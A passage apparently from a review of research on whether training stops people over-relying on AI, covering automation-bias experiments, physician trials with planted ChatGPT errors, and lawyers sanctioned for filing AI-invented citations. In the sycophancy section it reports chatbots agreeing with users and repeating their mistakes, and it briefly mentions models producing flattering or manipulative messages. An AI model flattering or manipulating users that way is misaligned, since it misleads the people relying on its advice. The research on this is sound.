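In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, 22% of the warned group overlooked it, about the same as the 18% in the other group. The warned students seem to have learned from one miss in the test what the others had learned in training.

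Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed faults watched the system more closely when the aid was silent, but they didn't check its diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment from the same research group, students trained with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Practice may therefore teach only the check that people practise. If every exercise on the officer's course contains a wrong figure, she may still not notice when a summary leaves out a warning about the bridge.

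A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked up every reading they needed to refute it.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. This is consistent with Bahner and colleagues' result, because training can make a mistake less common without eliminating it.

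### Why making the check may teach more than reading about it

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes that practice helps because people learn a rule for judging evidence mainly by trying to apply it themselves. According to the theory, reading the correct explanation teaches much less if they haven't tried first, but a failed attempt still helps if a correct explanation follows.

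Whether people try to check AI output depends partly on the exercise. If an instructor shows the officer a summary with an AI verdict that the load limit is right, and asks whether she agrees, she can just copy the verdict. If the instructor asks for the page of the annex that gives the limit for tracked vehicles, she has to open the annex. Trattner calls the second kind of exercise "check-requiring". An order to give a page reference for every figure in a brief would have a similar effect in her job.

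When an exercise doesn't force a check, people check more if they think the AI is unreliable. Trattner models their belief as a weighted average of what they have heard and what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct answers seen) ÷ (κ + answers seen)

Here κ is the weight the person gives the stated figure, measured in number of answers. Suppose an instructor tells the officer that 90% of summaries are accurate, and she gives this as much weight as ten summaries she has seen herself. After she sees 50 accurate summaries, her estimate is (9 + 50) ÷ 60, or 98%, so the lecture now has little effect on it. If her course had also included 20 practice summaries, half of them faulty, her estimate would be (9 + 10 + 50) ÷ 80, or 86%.

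In this model, practising on faulty output keeps the learner doubtful for longer than telling her the error rate does, though it may leave her more suspicious than the real error rate warrants. She might also discount the exercises because she knows the instructor planted the errors. The equation gives successes and failures equal weight, but Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that experiencing an aid's failures affects users more than experiencing its successes.

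The equation also assumes that people find out each time whether the AI was right, but the officer rarely does at work. When she misses a wrong figure, she takes the summary to be accurate, so her trust would grow even faster than the equation implies.

Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, and it predicts how well people judge claims later without AI, not how they respond to AI advice. He cites evidence that the benefits of media-literacy training and similar measures against false claims faded within weeks or months where researchers followed them up, but that rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or through a podcast, still helped people a year later. A specific checking rule might therefore outlast a general warning, although nobody has yet shown this for AI.

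### An assistant that agrees too readily

Chatbots tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. An officer who asks one "The limit is 70 tonnes, isn't it?" may get a yes for this reason. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to teach people to guard against this tendency. They gave 60 adults with little experience of chatbots imaginary survival situations in which they had to rank items by importance. Participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final one, twice before the training and twice after it.

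All 60 participants watched a short video on AI literacy that included a warning about sycophancy. In a second video, 28 of them learned general prompting tips, while the other 32 learned how to notice when an AI is merely agreeing with them and what to do about it. The advice included leaving their own opinions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The officer, for example, would ask which load limits the report gives, without mentioning the 70 tonnes.

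People whose first ranking contained more wrong items got advice containing more wrong items. Agreement with the user may not be the only reason, because an item that misleads people may mislead the model too. After the training, the odds that GPT-4o repeated a wrong item in the exact position where the user had put it were about 74% lower than in the comparison group. But it repeated wrong items overall about as often as before, and participants' final rankings did not improve. Before the training, the specially trained group's conversations had also shown more agreement than those of the other participants, so part of the drop may be a return to normal.

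This training was closer to a lesson than to practice, since participants watched videos and got no feedback on their attempts. It also mainly changed what the model wrote. People who learn to ask neutral questions may get better advice without becoming better at rejecting bad advice.

### Playing the part of a language model

The role-play lesson in *Train Yourself as an LLM* raised scores on an AI literacy scale and also changed people's decisions. Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to either the lesson, which took about 15 minutes, or a video on the history of AI. In the lesson, people predicted the next word as a model does, imitated sample answers, and then chose between replies as if a reward system were scoring them. They also saw how a model can produce flattering or manipulative messages.

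Each participant then dealt with an AI agent that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. People who had taken the lesson had 42% lower odds of going along with the agent, which would reduce a 50% chance of agreeing to about 37%. The confidence interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds, so the true effect could be very small.

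Literacy scores don't explain the effect. People with higher scores were no less likely to be persuaded, and trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the lesson and after the video. An evaluator who saw literacy rise and behaviour change could therefore have wrongly concluded that one caused the other.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson built a general resistance, since agreement fell in all three situations, including the request for charity. They also see signs of discernment, because among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everybody who refused, and participants knew that the money was imaginary. The evidence fits a greater reluctance to agree to any request better than an improved ability to tell the requests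 apart.

### Which of these outcomes count as reliance

Practice also improves prompting. In *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 979 students in an introductory computing course to four kinds of prompting lesson, each demanding more active work than the one before. Prompting improved in all four groups, with larger gains in the more demanding lessons. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2026), Xiao, Hou and colleagues had pupils in 11 secondary-school classrooms practise on realistic scenarios with a chatbot. The pupils wrote better prompts afterwards and felt more positive about using AI for learning. Better prompts and more positive attitudes are not evidence that learners check AI output more.

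The studies in this table recorded quite different things, and few of them are decisions to accept or reject AI output.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Is it an accept-or-reject decision about AI output? |
|---|---|---|
| Clerc and colleagues | Use of a suggested prompt | No, the prompts came from the researchers |
| Clerc and colleagues | Follow-up questions after a poor prompt | No, though asking again suggests that the pupil wanted a better answer |
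| Clerc and colleagues | Judgements of the chatbot's answers | Nearly, but pupils could judge an answer correct without using it |
| Bahner and colleagues | Faults missed and wrong diagnoses followed | Yes, but only for over-reliance |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | How far GPT-4o repeated users' mistakes | No, this describes the model's output |
| Fan and colleagues | Agreement to a request or recommendation | Yes, but a donation or a hotel has no right answer |
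| Xiao and colleagues | Quality of pupils' prompts | No |

### A trial in Chongqing

*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), a registry entry, describes a trial that measures reliance directly. It involved 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. Xiong randomly assigned each class to use a chatbot, a decision guide called TRACE, both or neither. TRACE takes students through five steps: defining the decision, reviewing the evidence, assessing the alternatives, clarifying the criteria, and acting while staying ready to revise. Over four weekly 45-minute sessions on career decisions, the guide shrank from full prompts to a brief cue.

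Xiong then took the guide away and gave the same ten AI recommendations to students from the two groups that had used AI. Some recommendations were sound, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or rested on too little information. Students passed an item only if they treated the advice appropriately, reached a suitable judgement and explained it adequately. Xiong also recorded how often they corrected a wrong first judgement after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a right one.

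Most types of advice on the list are faulty, so a student could often be right simply by distrusting everything. If Xiong divided the ten items evenly among the five types, only two recommendations were sound, and that student would have been right to be wary of the other eight. Requiring students to explain what was wrong with each one makes it harder to pass this way.

The registry entry, dated 31 August 2026, contains no results and lists no paper. Xiong registered the trial only after finishing it, so the registry can't be used to confirm that the main outcomes were fixed in advance, though according to the entry, the scoring key was final before recruitment began. Of the 120 students who had used both AI and the guide, 114 completed the reliance test, compared with 103 of the 120 who had used AI alone. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the group without the guide would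 look better than it should. Each group also had only six classes, which makes a modest effect hard to detect.

Data collection ended on 10 May, less than six weeks after the last training session. So even a clearly positive result would not show whether students still checked AI advice several months later, when no teacher was asking them to.

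## Physicians tested after a 20-hour AI course

The French workshop gave two hours of training to pupils who knew little about the science problems they later worked on. In Pakistan, physicians took a 20-hour course and then used AI for diagnosis, which is part of their job. Unlike the Estonian pupils solving puzzles, they could often work out the right answer themselves. If long training prevents over-reliance in anyone, it would probably do so in these physicians.

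### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

A team at the Lahore University of Management Sciences tested 44 physicians between June and August 2025. According to the team's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all of them had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

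The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose patients in six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and could choose to read ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) recommendation for each case. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three. According to the registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers intended trained doctors to be able to identify them.

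Three physicians graded the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. The marking scheme is in Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify* (2025), a registration dated two months before the trial began. Participants earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or contradicted them, choosing a top diagnosis and suggesting up to three next steps. The main score reflects reasoning as well as the final answer.

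The last column of this table is calculated from the published averages, on the assumption that the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference | Implied score on the three flawed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points | about 62% |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points | about 62% |

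The averages understate the harm because ChatGPT's advice contained no errors in half of the second group's cases. On the cases with flawed advice, the group's accuracy on the top diagnosis probably fell by about 29 points. Only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors. If the errors harmed only those people, their accuracy on the cases with flawed advice fell by about 41 points, and roughly half of their top diagnoses were still right.

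The trial was small, with 44 physicians instead of the planned 50. But the confidence interval for the main difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Two groups with the same training

Both groups had taken the course, and the trial admitted only physicians with at least 10 hours of training, so it had no untrained group for comparison. It shows that trained physicians can still follow wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points to the same errors, in which case the course would have prevented about half the loss, or 14 points, in which case it would have prevented none.

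AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, went further, concluding that over-reliance "isn't an education problem" but a neurobiological one. It also attributed the 14-point reduction to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI, and the trial compared sound advice with partly wrong advice.

That comparison also makes it harder to attribute the difference to automation bias, as the researchers do. A physician who rejects a flawed recommendation and diagnoses the patient herself may still score lower than a colleague who got the right answer from ChatGPT, because she had less help. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from following wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, and only a third group without AI could separate the two effects.

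Other research suggests that at least part of the loss is real harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below baseline.

### Experience of the subject

Knowing medicine well can also protect a physician, whatever she knows about AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

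| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience in the subject seems to help people reject bad advice, but not reliably. Since years of reading mammograms did not make radiologists reliable at this, there is reason to doubt that a course of a few days would.

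The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. The researchers made up the AI's suggestions, and about a third of the later ones were wrong, a higher error rate than a hospital would accept from a real product.

### Gains when the model is mostly right

The Lahore team had already run a trial without planted errors. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, it trained 60 physicians, then randomly assigned them to use either a language model alongside their normal resources or the normal resources alone. According to LUMS, the team's university, the model was GPT-4o, the training lasted 20 hours and the results have since appeared in *Nature Health*.

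Of the 58 physicians who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted gap was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case, so extra time does not explain the higher scores.

An earlier American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost no gain in accuracy from ChatGPT Plus among 50 physicians who had not taken such a course. Those using it reached a median accuracy of 76.3%, against 73.7% for those using conventional sources, according to UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses*. ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%. Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, said this probably meant doctors needed formal training in using AI.

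Comparing the two trials doesn't show that the Pakistani course caused the difference in their results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, says that recent work suggests benefits may be stronger when AI literacy training accompanies the model. But the American physicians scored 73.7% without AI and the Pakistani ones 42.6%, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve, and the trials used different models. The Lahore trial can't measure what the course added either, because every physician in it had taken the course, including those who then worked without AI.

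The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who were using it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may not have asked the question that would have produced one. The physicians still did better than the model in 31% of cases, so they should not necessarily have copied everything. Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed.

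The trained physicians in the two Lahore trials therefore had opposite problems. In one trial they followed ChatGPT when it was wrong, and in the other they did worse than they would have by following it every time. A sterner lecture about AI errors might have reduced the first problem and made the second one worse. Better discrimination between correct and incorrect advice (d′), rather than a different threshold for accepting advice (c), would have helped in both trials.

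### Medical students after a lecture

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, studied 185 second-year medical students who had not started clinical training. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

Accuracy improved on average, rising for 65 students, falling for 26 and staying the same for the other 94. Students who had done worst without AI gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and luck probably played a part, as in He and colleagues' experiment.

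The students also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning. Those whose accuracy fell and those whose accuracy rose both reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence.

The ratings are weak evidence of whether students could tell good influence from bad. A student who moved the right diagnosis down her list because of the chatbot was correct to report that it had influenced her. The researchers would have had to ask whether students thought the AI had improved their rankings. The fall in accuracy among 26 students is more informative, since it shows that 14% of the class still ended up further from the right answer after a lecture on AI's limits. Some might have done so without AI, by reconsidering. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so it can't show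 whether the lecture reduced the number of students who became less accurate.

Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases, followed by a discussion led by teaching staff. Without the discussion, a student who has talked herself out of the right diagnosis won't find out.

### A traffic light beside the advice

In the Lahore team's next study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both groups worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues each time they opened a recommendation.

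The first cue was a line at the top giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green light. To produce it, the researchers asked three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) how confident they were in the recommendation and averaged their answers. The registry entry from the Lahore University of Management Sciences gives the rules for the colours:

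- Red meant that the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so the physician should look especially hard.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident, though a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. This gain is not comparable to the 14-point loss in the 2025 trial, which used a different model and compared different things.

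Both groups were trained and faced the same errors, so this trial isolates the effect of the cues, but not which of the two cues was responsible. The light is the more likely source of any improvement in telling sound advice from flawed advice, because it gives physicians a reason to doubt one answer more than another, while the accuracy figure resembles the messages that Vicente and Matute tested. But the 7.6-point difference is an average over sound and flawed cases, so physicians may have rejected more errors, trusted more of the sound advice, or both.

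### Changing the interface or the user

The argument for putting effort into design is that a cue appears when someone is making a decision, while a lesson has to be remembered until then. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, points out that human oversight of AI assumes people will review its output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. People also can't count on feeling doubtful when the AI is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI tool suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

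Unlike a course, a light can also point to a specific claim. If the staff officer's software had a second model compare each summary with the full report, it could flag only the 70 tonnes. The officer would then know which line to check in the hour she has left, without having to remember anything about language models.

The light is itself AI advice, so if it is wrong, the physician has two bad sources instead of one. Averaging the three models' confidence can also hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 75%, two models are 95% confident in a recommendation and the third is only 50% confident. The average is 80%, so the light is orange despite the third model's low confidence.

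Planted errors may also be easier for the light to catch than natural ones. Because the researchers inserted the mistakes, a model asked to judge the result had a fair chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models that learned from similar text may make the same one, and all three may be confident in it. The trial doesn't show how often that would happen in a clinic.

Wrong AI estimates can also mislead people who have already judged a case correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's breast-cancer risk. When they had classified the image correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

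Adding explanations to AI suggestions, another popular design change, has a mixed record. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in AI suggestions, including wrong ones. Interface changes, like staff training, are not a single remedy, so each design needs its own trial that includes wrong AI advice.

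The evidence doesn't yet show that design works better than instruction, because Qazi and colleagues tested the cues only on physicians already trained in prompting and in evaluating a model's output. A physician who sees a red light knows to look harder, but she still has to work out what is wrong with the recommendation, and her training may help her do that. Physicians without the course might gain more from the lights, since they have more mistakes to avoid, or less, if they don't know what to do when one turns red.

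## Lawyers who filed AI-invented citations

Lawyers can catch an AI's mistakes more easily than the physicians in Lahore could, because they only have to look up each precedent a chatbot lists, not notice a subtle flaw in a diagnosis. They also have strong reasons to check, since a false citation can end in a public reprimand and the other side will be looking for mistakes. If knowing that AI invents things were enough to make people check, invented citations should be rare in court by now.

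### Mata v. Avianca and the cases since

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury used ChatGPT to find precedents because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the man's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris.

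The case became famous, and Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post named after the database, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

Charlotin's database lists court decisions worldwide in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. The counts below come from that database, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the legal-data company Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

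| Date | Decisions listed | Added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 160 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 150 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | about 100 |

New cases may be appearing more slowly. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. But Charlotin often adds decisions late, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of the older cases were added after that.

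Charlotin credits the decline largely to better AI tools, not to more careful lawyers. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland bar association, Langham (2026) sees a systemic problem in the same data.

In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American decisions involving AI-invented citations. Most of them, 885 (59%), involved people representing themselves, and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' share was about the same a year earlier, but their cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

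### Lawyers who knew the risk

The fullest record of a lawyer who knew the risk and didn't check is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system. In June 2023, its general counsel had warned all its lawyers by email that a language model's output can look perfectly researched and still be wholly inaccurate. The policy in that email required lawyers to get written permission from the head of their practice group before using such tools for research, and to check every result by traditional methods.

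In May 2025, Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added five citations to two motions without looking any of them up. Some of the cases did not exist, and others shared a name with a real case about something else. Reeves told the court he had known about the policy and not followed it. He offered no excuse and asked the judge not to punish his colleagues.

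Two colleagues also failed to catch the invented citations. William Cranford, who drafted and filed the motions, read the partner's additions only for grammar and typing errors, because he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the group, skimmed one motion on a Sunday night and did not read the other. Neither knew that Reeves had used AI.

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. She spared the firm sanctions because it had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), she cited the firm's repeated warnings as a reason a fine and a reprimand were not enough for the lawyers. The 2023 email therefore protected the firm and counted against Reeves, though it had not made him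 check the citations. Lunsford told the court that no one had ever asked him for permission to use ChatGPT.

A New York lawyer received a warning from the judge in his own case, which is harder to forget than a general email from two years earlier. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he filed a brief in a trademark dispute in June 2025, and 14 of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain. His explanation also contained a false citation, so she reminded him that new technology did not excuse him from verifying his cases. He then filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case.

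He said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He may have considered this checking, but he never looked up the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client because of his conduct. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Other lawyers deny or play down their use of AI, which makes it hard to tell what they knew. In a Texas case before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a lawyer filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements. She first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. Later she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments, and the judges did not believe her. They fined her $2,500 and would probably have been more lenient if she had been frank. Chief Judge Elrod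 (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, wrote that the problem had grown despite news stories, courses for practising lawyers and pleas from judges, and that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

Judges have also issued orders with AI-invented citations. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit took a case away from a Mississippi federal judge after his court issued an order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the court said that the draft should never have gone on the record. A state judge in Oklahoma admitted that an order he had drafted with ChatGPT's help cited two nonexistent cases.

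In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 judgments in 2026 that mentioned undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million oil dispute relied on a ruling that an AI had made up. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), a barrister's running list, goes back further and includes suspected cases.

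A senior crown prosecutor also cited an invented case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone who gets an AI answer this way may never have decided to use AI, and might not have thought of a warning about chatbots.

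### Why nobody looked the cases up

Lack of time may explain many of these filings. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. She describes overworked lawyers with little support, for whom AI must seem like a godsend. But she says small practices make up most of the profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if they were no more careless than large firms.

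Time pressure also can't explain everything. Reeves sent back one set of changes at 2:45 on a Sunday morning, but looking up five citations takes only a few minutes. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that can help. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a warning seemed to help because people could check each sample by looking at it. The lawyers could check their citations almost as easily, and some had received stronger warnings, so an easy check is not always enough.

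Reeves may not have checked because he was sure of the law. He was right, since the firm's corrected motions made the same points with real cases. The firm asked Manasco to take this into account, but she refused, partly because leniency would further tempt lawyers who are already confident in their conclusions to use AI without checking it. Such lawyers regard citations as a formality and see no point in looking them up. The staff officer would be in the same position if she already believed that the bridge could carry 70 tonnes.

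Dividing the work among several people can also leave it unchecked. Cranford assumed that his supervisors had checked what they added, and Lunsford assumed that someone else had. Neither knew that a model was involved, so a lesson on how language models fail would probably not have helped them, but a rule that whoever signs must open every cited case would have. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people file papers under his login. One brief still contained the line in which an AI tool introduced its "revised and more coherent version of the text".

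Some lawyers trust a tool because a legal publisher sells it. The researcher Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such products made things up in 17% to 33% of cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their study was published in 2025, and current products may do better. In April 2026 a lawyer in the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill found that 117 of the 587 American decisions involving lawyers name the AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT appears more often, but nobody knows how much lawyers use each tool, so these figures don't show which is safer.

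Nothing in the filing process forces a check. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments called the rule unnecessary because lawyers must already submit accurate information, and the court dropped it. A certificate might have achieved little, since Cranford had already vouched for his motions by signing them, and he told the court that he understood this.

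After the scandal, Butler Snow promised a stricter procedure requiring lawyers to confirm before filing that each cited authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. This resembles what Trattner calls a check-requiring exercise only if lawyers must consult an independent source. When the court in the Avianca case demanded the opinions, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT and got invented ones.

Software could look up every citation before a lawyer files a brief, much as the coloured lights flagged doubtful advice for physicians. It would catch cases that don't exist, but it might miss a false quotation from a real case, which Elrod says is now a common form of the problem. It would also miss invented facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

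### What the counts leave out

Reeves and the New York trademark lawyer both received clear warnings and still did not check their citations. It is hard to tell whether warnings have made checking more common, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI.

Hicks cites a 2026 industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Neither figure measures how many of them had training. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, researchers who ran an AI-text detector on complaints filed in American federal courts put the share of AI text in 2026 at 18%, but their study was largely about people without lawyers. If lawyers' use of AI grew faster than the number of cases with invented citations, the proportion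 of users who failed to check their citations may have fallen even as the number of cases rose.

A rough calculation suggests that many lawyers do check AI-generated citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts each. GPT-5.1, the newest model mentioned, invented 6.57% of its citations. At about ten citations per draft, roughly half of its drafts would contain at least one fake if the errors were spread at random. American courts catch about 40 lawyers a month filing fake citations, which seems low given how widely AI is used, if most lawyers were filing drafts like these unchecked. But lawyers may also not be asking chatbots for citations, or many of the fakes may be going unnoticed.

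Publicity also makes fakes easier to catch, because judges and opposing lawyers who know that AI invents cases look up citations that seem odd. In the Alabama case, the prisoner's lawyers found the false citations and suggested that AI was to blame. Some of the growth in the database may therefore come from awareness that prompts opposing lawyers, rather than the lawyers who used the AI, to check citations.

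The database contains only failures that a court noticed. Charlotin states that it does not track all fake citations, and Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) adds that he has not openly documented how he collects the cases. To measure over-reliance, researchers would also need to know how many errors lawyers caught and deleted. The database does not cover under-reliance, such as a lawyer discarding a real and useful precedent because a chatbot suggested it.

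Judges sometimes make the same mistake when they reason about punishment. According to the website Legal AI Governance, Manasco wrote in the Alabama case that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". But the lawyers whom fines did deter never appear in a sanctions order, so the number of cases doesn't prove that fines are too weak, though she may be right that they are.

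Lawyers' statements about what they knew are also unreliable, because they make them while facing punishment. A lawyer may plead ignorance to seem less culpable, while a firm has reason to show how often it warned its staff. Judges also look for evidence of knowledge, since some sanctions require them to find bad faith. The orders may therefore overstate how many of the lawyers knew the risk. Pfefferkorn concluded that in many of her 114 cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce false results. Those cases are evidence that some lawyers were still unaware of the risk, so they don't show that awareness fails to prevent these filings.

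Butler Snow's investigation is unusual because it also covered work that nobody had complained about. The firm paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from the cases in which these lawyers had appeared, and the reviewers found no other fabrications. This suggests that the failure was rare in the group's work, but it is weak evidence about checking AI output, because Reeves said that he had used a public chatbot for citations only in the two motions and had checked neither.

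News coverage and a firm-wide email also provide much less instruction than a course. Butler Snow promised "additional" training after the scandal, so its lawyers may have had some before, but the order doesn't describe any practice in catching false citations. Charlotin's database has no field for training, so nobody can use it to compare lawyers who took an AI course with those who didn't.

Pfefferkorn suggests that every state bar require courses on AI research tools, though she expects some lawyers to complete them and file invented cases anyway. If some states required the courses before others, researchers could compare how often lawyers in each state were caught filing invented cases. They would also have to check whether judges in those states had started looking harder for such filings.

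## What phishing training did to clicking

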